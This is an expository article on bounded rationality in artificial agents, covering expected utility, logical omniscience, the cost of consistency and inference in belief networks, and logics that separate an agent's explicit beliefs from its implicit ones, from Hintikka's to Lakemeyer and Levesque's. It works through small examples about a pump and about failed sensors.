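# Consistent beliefs that are not readily available: bounded rationality in expert systems and artificial agents

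## What decision theory asks of beliefs, and why machines fall short

Bounded rationality is the rationality possible for an agent with limited information, memory, time and computing power. The idea arose in economics in the 1950s as a criticism of decision theory, the mathematical account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up when they tried to build programs that make choices. Such a program may hold perfectly consistent beliefs and still fail to use them. It may not yet have worked out the conclusion it needs, or it may have the conclusion in memory but not find it in time. The agent that decision theory describes cannot fail in either way, because all its beliefs are available from the start.

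### Expected utility

That agent ranks its options by expected utility: the average of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, write it as

EU(c) = Σ P(o | c) × U(o)

where c is a choice, the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P(o | c) is the probability of that outcome if the agent makes the choice, and U(o) is its value, or utility. The computer scientist Jon Doyle works through the smallest useful case in a survey of rationality in artificial intelligence (Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*). Action A leads to one of two states, worth 5 and 7, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9:

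0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8

If the only alternative is an action B with a guaranteed value of 6.5, the agent takes A. If the agent had believed the two states were equally likely, A's expected value would have been 6 and the agent would have taken B. The choice changes only because the beliefs do, since the outcomes are the same in both cases.

The utilities are less arbitrary than they look. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences obey three axioms behaves as if it were maximising a sum of this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry sets out the axioms. First, the agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never form a cycle. Second, if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as attractive to it as B. Third, mixing the same prospect into two gambles in the same proportion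 does not reverse its preference between them.

### Complete, consistent, available

All this places three separate demands on the agent's beliefs.

Decision theory requires beliefs to be complete, with a probability for every contingency. Doyle objects that in realistic problems most of these numbers are missing, and that there would be too many to write down even if someone supplied them. Suppose the agent knows only that the better outcome of A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.95. The expected utility of A then lies between 6.2 and 6.9. A still beats a certain 6, but against a certain 6.5 neither option is best under every probability the agent allows. Doyle proposes to call a choice "reasonable" if at least one admissible probability makes it best, so both options are reasonable here. Whether such gaps in belief are a fault is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy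 calls the matching axiom for preferences "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", and people do not usually think themselves irrational for having no opinion about a situation they have never considered.

Decision theory requires beliefs to be consistent. For degrees of belief, this means coherence, or agreement with the laws of probability. Every probability must lie between 0 and 1, a logical truth must have probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens must be the sum of their separate probabilities. The usual argument for coherence is that an incoherent agent should be willing to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. For example, an agent that gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it stays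 dry. It pays $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. Proponents of decision theory use similar arguments against agents with incomplete beliefs, but Doyle finds these much weaker.

No axiom of decision theory requires beliefs to be readily available. The theory sets a standard for the choice, not for how the agent reached it, so a fixed rule that happens to pick the best option is as rational as a long calculation. Doyle compares such a rule to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day. But the choice must be the best one given everything the agent believes. A belief the agent reaches after the deadline cannot have influenced the choice, so if the two agree, it is by luck or because somebody designed a good rule beforehand. Deadlines also depend on the setting. A doctor may have days to make a diagnosis in an office but only minutes to make the same diagnosis in an emergency room,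 so a belief that is available in time in the office can come too late in the emergency room.

### How coherence brings in logical omniscience

Coherence reaches further than the betting example suggests. Suppose that a statement A logically implies a statement B. Then every situation in which A is true is one in which B is true, and the probability of B splits into two parts:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

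The last term cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A), and a proposition may never be more probable than its consequences. An agent that is certain of A must therefore be certain of everything that follows from A, however long the proof, and of every logical truth, a requirement called logical omniscience.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie the modern subjective theory, pointed out in 1967 that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would end in paradox.

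Two small examples are enough to show what the requirement involves.

Pump 3 is off. If pump 3 is off, tank T is not cooled. If tank T is not cooled, valve V must be opened. Must V be opened?

In this example of reasoning by cases, sensor 1 or sensor 2 has failed. If sensor 1 has failed, maintenance should be called. If sensor 2 has failed, maintenance should be called. Should maintenance be called?

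The answer to both is yes, as a truth table shows. The table has one row for each way of making the basic statements true or false, so N statements need 2^N rows, as a teaching page from the University of Miami explains. A conclusion follows if it holds in every row where all the premises hold. Each example has three basic statements and so eight rows. In CHAIN, the premises all hold in only one row, where the pump is off, the tank is uncooled and the valve must be opened. In CASES, they all hold in three rows (sensor 1 alone has failed, sensor 2 alone, or both). Maintenance is needed in all three, so the agent can be sure that it should call without learning which sensor broke.

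Coherence constrains an agent's belief in a conclusion even when the premises are uncertain. Suppose the agent gives each premise of CHAIN a probability of 0.95, with "if" read as the material conditional. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 0.15, so the probability of "V must be opened" must be 0.85 or higher. An agent that assigns it 0.5 violates the laws of probability, even though its probabilities for the premises were sensible.

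For statements in full first-order logic, which can use "all" and "some", no machine can meet this demand even in principle. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it follows from given premises. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak reports his surprise at finding no earlier discussion of the fact that an ideal rational agent would have to do what no algorithm can. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) concludes that the degrees of belief of a logically omniscient agent are not computable either. A program that could compute them, and reserved probability 1 for the logical truths, could determine whether any given statement is a logical truth, which Church showed no program can do.

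### Memory, and systems that rebuild their conclusions

CHAIN and CASES contain nothing of that sort, and a machine can solve either in an instant. The practical difficulties come with size. As Doyle points out, decision theory's axioms imply that the agent has probabilities and utilities for infinitely many possibilities, but a computer has a finite memory. Finite problems can cause trouble too, since just thirty yes-or-no facts combine into more than a billion possible states. Savage's own remedy was to decide within "small worlds", which group together states that differ only in ways irrelevant to the decision. A pump controller, for example, can ignore the price of copper. But somebody has to decide what the small world includes, and whatever is left out has no influence on the choice.

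Another remedy is to store only premises and derive conclusions when someone asks for them. Expert systems do this. They are programs that answer questions in a specialist field from rules or probabilities that experts have supplied. The classic example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infectious diseases. MYCIN applied if-then rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the question and working back to the facts. To establish in CHAIN that V must be opened, a backward-chaining program looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds one that requires T not to be cooled. It then finds a second rule, by which T is not cooled if pump 3 is off. Its memory already contains the fact that pump 3 is off, so it concludes that T is not cooled and therefore that V must be opened. When no rule could settle a point, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the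 answer. It kept its findings only for the length of a consultation and started again with the next patient.

The system therefore derives "V must be opened" on request instead of retrieving it from the store, and whether it can do so depends on the procedure as much as on the premises. In CASES, a plain backward chainer takes "call maintenance" as its goal and tries the rule for sensor 1, but no fact or rule establishes that sensor 1 has failed. It tries the rule for sensor 2 and fails in the same way. It then stops without reaching the conclusion, although it is valid, because it never reasons from the premise that one sensor or the other has failed. Some programs do argue by cases, but they have more to search through.

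Time was also a problem for MYCIN. Schut and Wooldridge give the example of a specimen that takes 48 hours to identify with confidence. MYCIN could not reach a decision before then, but a physician often has to act on the early signs of bacterial growth.

### What consistency costs

A system that builds its answers one at a time can also contradict itself across questions. For example, a machine may know that exactly one of three sensors has failed but have no reason to suspect any one more than the others. Asked whether sensor 1 has failed, it answers no, because that is unlikely. It answers no for sensors 2 and 3 for the same reason. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the three cannot all be true. *Typical models* (2011) calls this "oblivious" reasoning. The system can avoid such contradictions by checking each new answer against all the earlier ones, which in general takes more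 time.

How much more? Cherniak estimated what it would take to check a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table, in this case by looking for at least one row where all of them are true. He imagined an ideal computer that checks a row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for the whole history of the universe. The sum is easy to redo:

- A proton is about 10⁻¹³ cm across and light covers 3 × 10¹⁰ cm in a second, so a row takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds and the machine checks 3 × 10²³ rows a second. (The article prints a crossing time nearly ten times too long, but its total uses very nearly the right rate.)
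- Cherniak took the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds.
- The product is about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows.

The machine would just have time to finish a table for 137 independent propositions, which has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ rows. With 138 propositions the table has 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows, and the machine would still be working on it today. Using the current figure of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe lowers the limit only from 137 propositions to 136, because each extra proposition doubles the table. For comparison, Cherniak's rough inventory of an adult human mind came to about three million elements.

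The estimate is slightly pessimistic, because a truth table is about the slowest way to check consistency. Modern programs called SAT solvers skip most of the rows and routinely handle industrial problems with many thousands of statements. But nobody has found a method that is fast on every set of beliefs, and there is good reason to think none exists.

That reason comes from complexity theory, and it applies to probabilities as well as to logic. Many later expert systems replaced rules with a belief network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows for direct influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the nodes that point to it. Such a network solves the memory problem, because a few small tables fix the probability of every combination of values. It is also coherent by construction. To use it, the system has to compute the probability of one node (a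 disease, say) given the observed values of others (the symptoms). In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that doing this exactly is NP-hard.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, not exponentially. Notes from the University of Illinois use graph colouring as an example, since a colouring with k colours may be hard to find but is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* entry lists this as an open conjecture.

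The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Take the formula that the Illinois notes use to illustrate one standard hard problem:

(X or Y or Z) and (X or not-Y or not-Z) and (X or W or Y)

The puzzle is whether W, X, Y and Z can each be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. A network can represent this puzzle. It has a node for each letter, true with probability one half, and a node for each bracket, true exactly when its bracket is. Further nodes join the brackets two at a time until a single final node represents the whole formula. The final node is true with probability 11/16, because 11 of the 16 equally likely assignments satisfy the formula. Any probability above zero means that the puzzle has a solution. A program that computed such probabilities quickly in every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, and with them every other problem in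 NP.

This result concerns the worst case. Suermondt and Cooper (1991) point out in *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference can take exponential time when the network may have any shape and any of its nodes may serve as evidence, but that some exact algorithms do much better on certain classes of network. The best-known easy case is networks in which at most one path joins any two nodes. Another response is to compute answers in advance, as in *Algorithms for Bayesian belief network precomputation* (1991), which saves time but uses more memory. With 20 possible symptoms, each present, absent or unobserved, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of evidence to prepare for.

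A belief network is therefore a clear example of consistent beliefs that are not readily available. Its tables determine a single coherent probability for every question one could ask it, but computing some of those probabilities takes longer than a doctor can wait.

### Simon and Good

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, had framed the general problem in 1955. He wanted to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the name "bounded rationality" to 1957, while Doyle credits it to the 1955 paper.) Simon's best-known proposal was satisficing, in which the agent sets a threshold, or "aspiration level", and takes an option that meets it. With a threshold of 6, an agent that looked first at B, with its certain 6.5,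 would stop there, avoiding further search but missing the extra 0.3 it would have gained from A, which was worth 6.8.

Satisficing alone does not settle whether that was a good trade, since the threshold has to come from somewhere. The statistician I. J. Good put the question in a form that decision theory can handle by distinguishing two types of rationality, as the encyclopedia entry *Bounded Rationality* (Doyle 1998) reports. Type 1 rationality is the ordinary ideal, which ignores any utility lost by thinking, and Type 2 rationality maximises expected utility with that loss counted in. Suppose that an agent could act now for an expected utility of 6.5, or think for another minute and find an action worth 6.8, but that the delay would reduce its utility by 0.5. A Type 1 agent takes the action worth 6.8 because it ignores the loss from delay. A Type 2 agent acts at once because thinking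 would leave it with 6.3.

The difference, here minus 0.2, is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation. In a 1987 workshop paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Eric Horvitz argued that systems without the resources for a full analysis should weigh their approximations this way.

Taken literally, Type 2 rationality makes the agent's problem harder, although it looks like the allowance for the effort of thinking that Savage had asked for. The agent now has to find both the best action and the best amount of thought to spend on finding it, and working out that amount takes thought too. Doyle thinks reasoning about reasoning can be organised to avoid a crippling circularity, and practical systems do this by using only a crude calculation of how much to think. He also doubts that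 anyone will find a single right theory of bounded rationality, because there are so many ways to weaken the ideal. He seems right, partly because "falling short of the ideal" covers several different conditions.

### Four defects

When asked whether valve V must be opened, a control program might reply, "I don't know." At least four different states of its memory could produce that reply.

The belief may be missing. For example, a program may have no record of whether pump 3 is on or off and no way to infer it, so it needs a sensor reading. Doyle calls this fundamental incompleteness, to distinguish it from the difficulty of working out the consequences of what the program already believes.

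One belief may also contradict another. Suppose the night shift entered pump 3 as off, the day shift entered it as running, and the program cannot tell which entry to trust. More inference makes this worse, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that V must be opened and that it must stay shut. Removing the contradiction means giving up a belief, but Doyle notes that it may be rational to leave a contradiction in place if finding and removing it would take too long.

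A third program has all the premises of CHAIN in memory. They are consistent and settle the matter, but the program has not combined them, so the conclusion is implied but not derived. Hector Levesque calls what an agent readily assents to explicit belief, and everything that follows from it implicit belief. The program needs more time or a better procedure, and a new sensor would not help. Decision theory has trouble even describing this state. If the program puts V at 0.5 because it has no better estimate, the theory classes it as incoherent, along with the program whose log entries conflict, although no two sentences in the third program's memory disagree.

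Finally, the program may have derived the answer yesterday and stored it explicitly under the valve's part number. If today's question mentions only the tank, the program searches the entries for the tank and finds nothing. This belief is stored but not retrieved, and a better index or a better cue would fix the problem. Extra time may fix both this problem and that of the underived conclusion, because a program that cannot find yesterday's answer can sometimes derive it again from the premises. An observer who sees only the reply therefore can't tell which problem the program had. Rephrasing the question is a better test, because mentioning the valve's part number helps only a program that has already stored the answer.

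## Logics that separate explicit from implicit belief

The standard logic of belief cannot represent a program that stores the premises of CHAIN, the pump example, but has not yet combined them. In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka modelled an agent's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be as far as the agent can tell. The agent believes a sentence if it is true in every one of those worlds. If a program does not know whether pump 3 is off, its set includes worlds where the pump is off and worlds where it is running. When the program learns that the pump is off, it drops the worlds where it is running.

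Logical omniscience follows in three lines:

1. The agent believes A, so A is true in every world in its set.
2. A logically implies B, so B is true in every world where A is true.
3. Therefore B is true in every world in the set, and the agent believes B.

The same argument works for any number of premises. In CHAIN and CASES the worlds are the rows of the truth table, so Hintikka's agent answers yes to both questions immediately, and it would answer just as quickly if the proof were much longer.

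*Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen, 2015) cites an early review, from 1964, that found Hintikka's notions of knowledge and belief "much too strong". It also cites a later remark by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that computation makes no sense as an activity of an agent that fits these notions. Such an agent would have nothing left to compute. Hintikka had mentioned another reading, on which his theory describes what follows from the agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, but he did not favour it.

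His own reply, in 1975, was to allow impossible worlds. Line 2 of the derivation assumes that every world in the agent's set obeys the laws of logic. But an agent that hasn't combined the three premises of CHAIN cannot rule out a world where all of them are true and the valve may stay shut. Such a world is impossible, but if the agent's set contains one, the agent believes the premises without believing the conclusion.

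If the theory allows all impossible worlds, any list of sentences can be somebody's beliefs. For each sentence missing from the list, we can add a world where the whole list is true and that sentence is not, so the model only repeats the list. Hintikka wanted something stricter and used models devised by the logician Veikko Rantala, in which a world is like an urn whose contents may change between draws. An agent that draws only a few balls does not notice the change. Each "all" or "some" nested inside another corresponds to a further draw, so a contradiction can stay hidden from an agent that examines sentences only to a certain depth. This is a theory of limited reasoning, but an agent with urn worlds still answers CHAIN and CASES at once, because they contain no "all" or "some".

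### Levesque's situations

In 1984 Hector Levesque proposed a rule for impossible worlds that also covers "and", "or" and "not". He replaced worlds with situations. A situation may support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, both or neither. A situation that describes the pump room and leaves out the tank supports neither the truth nor the falsity of "tank T is not cooled". A situation that supports both is incoherent, like the log with conflicting entries for pump 3. For compound sentences the conditions are:

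- A situation supports the truth of "not A" if it supports the falsity of A, and the falsity of "not A" if it supports the truth of A.
- It supports the truth of "A or B" if it supports the truth of at least one of them, and the falsity of "A or B" if it supports the falsity of both.
- It supports the truth of "A and B" if it supports the truth of both, and the falsity of "A and B" if it supports the falsity of at least one.

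"If A then B" is short for "not A, or B".

The agent's state of mind is a set of situations. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation in the set supports its truth. To define implicit belief, Levesque went back to possible worlds, which are the situations that support either the truth or the falsity of each basic statement, but never both. A possible world is compatible with a situation if it agrees with everything the situation supports. The agent implicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every possible world compatible with at least one situation in the set. No possible world is compatible with an incoherent situation, so incoherent situations don't affect implicit belief. Implicit belief therefore works as belief did for Hintikka, and it includes every explicit belief.

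Write CHAIN with OFF for "pump 3 is off", UNCOOLED for "tank T is not cooled" and OPEN for "valve V must be opened":

- OFF
- not-OFF or UNCOOLED
- not-UNCOOLED or OPEN

A situation can support both the truth and the falsity of OFF, support the falsity of UNCOOLED, and leave OPEN undecided. It then supports the first premise because it supports OFF, the second because it also supports not-OFF, and the third because it supports not-UNCOOLED, but it does not support OPEN. An agent with this situation in its set can therefore explicitly believe all three premises without explicitly believing that the valve must be opened. The agent still believes the conclusion implicitly, because the situation is incoherent and so does not count toward implicit belief.

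CASES comes out the same way. With S1 and S2 for the failure of each sensor and CALL for "maintenance should be called", the premises are:

- S1 or S2
- not-S1 or CALL
- not-S2 or CALL

A situation that supports S1, not-S1 and not-S2 supports all three premises but leaves CALL undecided.

The agent in CHAIN gets only as far as explicitly believing that the valve must be opened, or the pump is both off and not off, or the tank is both uncooled and cooled. An ordinary reasoner would strike out the two contradictions and conclude that the valve must be opened. Levesque's agent never strikes out a contradiction, so it cannot take even the first step from a fact and a rule to a conclusion. But it can believe a contradiction about pump 3 without believing every sentence, which classical logic would require. It also need not believe "the tank is uncooled or it is not" if it has never considered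 the tank.

Levesque showed that explicit belief can be checked quickly when the store and the question are both lists of clauses, where a clause is one or more basic statements or their negations joined by "or". The time needed grows no faster than the length of the store multiplied by the length of the question. Checking ordinary logical consequence for such lists is as hard as the logic puzzles of the previous section, for which nobody knows a fast method. The explicit test is quick because it only looks for a stored clause contained in the clause being asked about. Checking one clause against a store of a thousand takes at most a thousand comparisons. OPEN contains none of CHAIN's three premises, so the agent does not explicitly believe it.

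### Perfect reasoners in a weaker logic

Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi, who also worked on the logic of knowledge, objected to Levesque's logic. Klassen quotes Vardi's 1986 remark that Levesque's agents are "perfect reasoners in Anderson's and Belnap's relevance logic". Relevance logic rejects inferences whose premises are irrelevant to their conclusion, such as the step from a contradiction to an arbitrary sentence. Levesque's agents explicitly believe everything that follows from their explicit beliefs in such a logic, however long the proof, and Vardi doubted that real agents could do this any more than they could reason perfectly in classical logic. Fagin and Halpern also asked what it could mean for a sentence to be both true and false.

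A puzzle from Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque, in *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information*, shows how much Vardi's point matters. There are seven objects, a to g, and each may have property P, property Q, both or neither. Eight statements are known:

1. P(a) or P(e) or P(f)
2. P(a) or P(e) or Q(f)
3. P(a) or Q(e) or P(c)
4. P(a) or Q(e) or Q(c)
5. Q(a) or P(b) or P(d)
6. Q(a) or P(b) or Q(d)
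7. Q(a) or Q(b) or P(g)
8. Q(a) or Q(b) or Q(g)

Does some object have both properties? Suppose none does. If a has P, it lacks Q, so statements 5 and 6 require b to have P (otherwise d would have both properties). By the same reasoning, statements 7 and 8 require b to have Q, so b has both. If a lacks P, statements 1 to 4 require e to have both. The answer is therefore yes. But if the Q(d) in statement 6 were Q(c), the answer would be no.

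Most people need pencil and paper to solve this puzzle. Levesque's agent explicitly believes the right answer as soon as it believes the eight statements, because his logic agrees with classical logic wherever no "not" appears. But the same agent fails to conclude from "pump 3 is off" and "if pump 3 is off, tank T is not cooled" that the tank is not cooled.

This does not contradict the result about speed, because that result requires the question to be a list of clauses. "Some object has both properties" means that a has both, or b has both, and so on up to g. Rewriting it as clauses takes one clause for each way of choosing P or Q for every object, or 2^7 = 128 clauses. With thirty objects there would be more than a billion. Levesque later agreed with much of this criticism. According to Klassen, he and Gerhard Lakemeyer wrote in 2002 that his approach was too weak in some simple cases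 and required too much reasoning in others.

### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern proposed to leave Hintikka's worlds alone and add a filter. In their awareness logic, which they published in full in 1988, each world comes with a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes it and is aware of it:

explicit belief = implicit belief + awareness

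An awareness set that contains the premises of CHAIN but not OPEN represents a program that has not combined those premises. The same method handles CASES, with CALL left out. Awareness of a sentence can mean many things in this logic, such as having the right concepts, attending to the sentence at the moment, or being able to work out its truth within a time limit.

But the logic doesn't explain why OPEN is missing from the awareness set. Klassen calls the choice of its members "an entirely extralogical procedure". Kurt Konolige, who preferred to limit the agent's rules of inference (an approach discussed in the next section), complained in 1986 that mixing worlds and sentences gave no real insight into explicit belief. His complaint seems fair if the aim is to predict what a machine will do, because to write down the awareness set, an engineer would already have to know whether the controller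 will reach OPEN in time.

A natural way to make the awareness set less arbitrary is to require that an agent aware of a sentence also be aware of its parts. Explicit belief is then closed under implication, as Giordani notes in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*. A program that explicitly believes "if pump 3 is off, tank T is not cooled" is aware of "tank T is not cooled". It also believes this implicitly, so by definition it believes it explicitly, and repeating the step gives explicit belief in OPEN. So if awareness means having the vocabulary, a program that can state the rules of CHAIN already explicitly believes their conclusion.

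Giordani has two further objections. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic might be trying to find out whether a certain sentence follows from them. If it does, the mathematician implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it, so awareness logic counts it as an explicit belief, even though the mathematician is still unsure whether it is true. A defender could reply that awareness here should mean having found the proof. That gives the right result, but awareness is then just another name for what the theory was meant to explain.

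The other objection concerns implicit belief, which is supposed to be whatever follows from the explicit beliefs. In awareness logic, the worlds alone determine implicit belief. For any basic statement the agent is unaware of, there is a model where the agent implicitly believes that statement although nothing it explicitly believes implies it. Giordani therefore reverses the order of definition, starting with a database of the sentences the agent holds true and defining implicit belief as what follows from the database. This approach fits an expert system better, since its designers begin with a store of rules, but it still doesn't specify which consequences the system can reach in a given time.

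Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, found and repaired a related fault. In their example, two students must say whether angle x in a geometry problem is 30 degrees. The answer follows from three facts: two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite equal sides are equal, and the two angles in question add up to 60 degrees. To derive that sum, a student needs the theorem about exterior angles. Both students have learned the theorem, but only the first has it in mind during the exam, so the second cannot derive the sum or answer the question.

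Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, the second student still explicitly knows the answer. The student's implicit knowledge is closed under logical consequence, so it includes "x is 30 degrees", and the exam question makes the student aware of that sentence. The awareness filter applies only to the conclusion, not to the steps in between.

To correct this, Kubono and Tojo treat two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent if they differ only in matters the agent is unaware of. The second student is unaware of the sentence about the sum, and so cannot distinguish the actual world from one where the two angles do not add up to 60 degrees. In that second world nothing settles the size of x, so the student cannot distinguish it from a third world where x is not 30 degrees. An agent explicitly knows a sentence only if it is true in every world the agent can reach by a series of such steps. The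 answer is false in the third world, so the second student does not explicitly know it. The first student is aware of the sum, which blocks the first step, and so does explicitly know the answer.

The same repair works for a program that has no concept of the tank being cooled. It can be aware of the pump and the valve without explicitly knowing that the valve must be opened. But a program that explicitly knows all the premises of CHAIN must be aware of everything they mention, so it also explicitly knows the conclusion. Kubono and Tojo accept this limit. They give the example of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate because there are too many moves to search, and say that their notion of awareness isn't meant for such cases. A program that has not drawn a conclusion from premises it fully understands is the same kind of case.

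*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) shows that vocabulary does matter in its own right, using an example adapted from Stalnaker. William III of England knew that England could avoid war with France. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France", but he had no concept of nuclear war. Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore give every sentence a topic and treat an agent as ignorant of any sentence whose topic it does not grasp. More thinking would not have given William III the concept of nuclear war, whereas it would help a program with CHAIN.

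### Levels of belief

A theory of conclusions an agent has not derived needs a measure of the work needed to derive them. In 2004 Liu and colleagues built such a measure into the definition of belief by replacing the single notion of explicit belief with a series of levels, each of which allows the agent a little more reasoning than the one below.

They started from the idea that "or" has two uses in a knowledge base. It can express a rule, as in "not-OFF or UNCOOLED", which lets the agent infer one fact from another. It can also express incomplete knowledge, as in "S1 or S2", where the agent has to consider each possibility separately. Following rules takes little computation, but considering cases makes puzzles hard because the cases multiply.

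At level 0, the agent uses unit propagation but does not reason by cases. It starts with its stored clauses, and whenever it has a single statement on its own and a clause that contains the negation of that statement, it deletes the negation from the clause. It repeats this until nothing changes. It then believes every clause that contains one of the resulting clauses, and it can combine its beliefs in obvious ways, such as believing "A and B" when it believes A and believes B.

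In CHAIN, the agent's store contains OFF as a separate clause. The agent deletes not-OFF from "not-OFF or UNCOOLED", which leaves UNCOOLED. It then deletes not-UNCOOLED from "not-UNCOOLED or OPEN", which leaves OPEN. So it believes at level 0 that the valve must be opened. The conclusion of a chain of a hundred rules would also be believed at level 0, since unit propagation can run for any number of steps and takes time proportional to the size of the store.

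Every statement in CASES is a disjunction, so unit propagation cannot start and the agent does not believe CALL at level 0. The plain backward chainer of the previous section gave the same pair of answers. At level 1 the agent may split one clause by adding each of its parts in turn and checking that the conclusion follows at level 0 each time. Here it splits "S1 or S2". Adding S1 lets unit propagation reduce "not-S1 or CALL" to CALL, and adding S2 lets it reduce "not-S2 or CALL" to CALL, so the agent believes CALL at level 1.

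An agent believes a conclusion at level k if it can split a stored clause and reach the conclusion at level k − 1 in each case. In an example from Liu and colleagues, compatibility is mutual, everyone is compatible with Ann or Bob, Bob is not compatible with Fred, and Carol is compatible with Eve or Fred. The agent believes at level 0 that Fred is compatible with Ann, because deleting Bob leaves only Ann. To conclude that at least two people are compatible with Carol, the agent has to split "Ann or Bob" and then "Eve or Fred", so this belief appears only at level 2. The puzzle about seven objects needs level 8 because it contains no negations, so unit propagation has nothing to delete and the agent has to split all eight statements.

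### What the levels cost

Liu and colleagues proved that when the sentences contain no "all" or "some", the time to check a belief at level k grows at most in proportion to

(l × n)^(k+1)

where l is the size of the question and n is the size of the store. For a question of size 1 and a store of size 1,000, this is a thousand at level 0, a million at level 1 and a billion at level 2, apart from a constant factor. At level 8 it is 10²⁷. For any fixed level the time grows as a fixed power of the size, which is what complexity theorists mean by tractable, but only the lowest levels are practical.

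Within those limits, an agent never believes anything at any level that does not follow from its store, and it keeps its beliefs when it moves up a level. If the store consists of clauses, every consequence that can be written in a certain standard form appears at some level. The agent needs at most one split for each stored clause that has more than one part, because after those splits only plain facts remain. CASES has three such clauses but needs only one split.

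Liu and colleagues also allow rules about all objects, such as "everyone is compatible with Ann or Bob". Church's theorem shows that no algorithm can always determine what follows from such rules, but a program can always determine whether an agent holds a given belief at a given level. The program checks the objects named in the store or the question and only a few of the others, because the unnamed objects all behave alike.

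In exchange, the agent loses some familiar inferences. One is modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". It works at level 0 when A is a basic statement, but it can fail at any fixed level above that. Suppose the agent has to split a clause about the weather to establish that pump 3 is off, and another clause about the time of day to establish that the valve must be opened if the pump is off. It believes both at level 1, but it needs both splits to conclude that the valve must be opened, so that belief may appear only at level 2. This loss seems reasonable, since reaching the conclusion takes the work of both splits.

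The agent also cannot always infer "(A and B) or (A and C)" from "A and (B or C)" without moving up a level. Liu and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately, because an agent that could make this inference freely at every level could apply it repeatedly to the eight statements of the puzzle until the answer became obvious.

Other losses are harder to defend. Klassen imagines an agent who expects extreme weather, either hot and wet or cold and dry. If one symbol stands for "hot and wet" and another for "cold and dry", the agent can believe that one or the other is coming without believing which. If hot, wet, cold and dry have separate symbols, an agent that believes the same forecast at level 0 must believe one of the two alternatives. This happens because the logic builds all its level 0 beliefs from clauses, and "hot and wet, or cold and dry" is not a clause; it has nothing to do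 with effort. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) avoids the problem by storing sets of partial descriptions of the world instead of clauses. Hot and wet is one partial description and cold and dry is another, and the agent can believe that one of them is true without believing which.

### A different count of effort

*A First-Order Logic of Limited Belief Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque 2020) returns to worlds and measures effort in a new way. *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque 2026) presents the version without "all" and "some" and extends it. In their worlds, a basic statement is always true, false or both. At level 0, the agent believes whatever all its worlds support. The incoherent situations that kept Levesque's 1984 agent from solving CHAIN therefore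 return, but the agent now removes them gradually. At each level, it discards the worlds that can leave certain statements unsupported only by making some other statement both true and false.

These discards match a method of proof called resolution. One round of resolution takes every pair of clauses in which one contains a statement and the other its negation, deletes those two parts, and joins what remains. An agent's beliefs at level k are those it can read off after k rounds. In CHAIN, the first round produces UNCOOLED and "not-OFF or OPEN", and the second produces OPEN. In CASES, the first round produces "S2 or CALL" and "S1 or CALL", and the second produces CALL. Both conclusions are therefore at level 2, and the difference that Liu and colleagues found between the examples disappears. Longer chains now need more rounds, but only slightly more, because each round can double the number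 of rules that a clause spans. A chain of a hundred rules needs seven rounds.

The seven-object puzzle contains no negations, so every world, coherent or not, that supports the eight statements also supports the answer. The agent therefore believes the answer at level 0.

| Model | CHAIN | CASES | Seven-object puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hintikka | yes | yes | yes |
| Levesque (1984), explicit belief | no | no | yes |
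| Liu and colleagues | level 0 | level 1 | level 8 |
| Lakemeyer and Levesque | level 2 | level 2 | level 0 |

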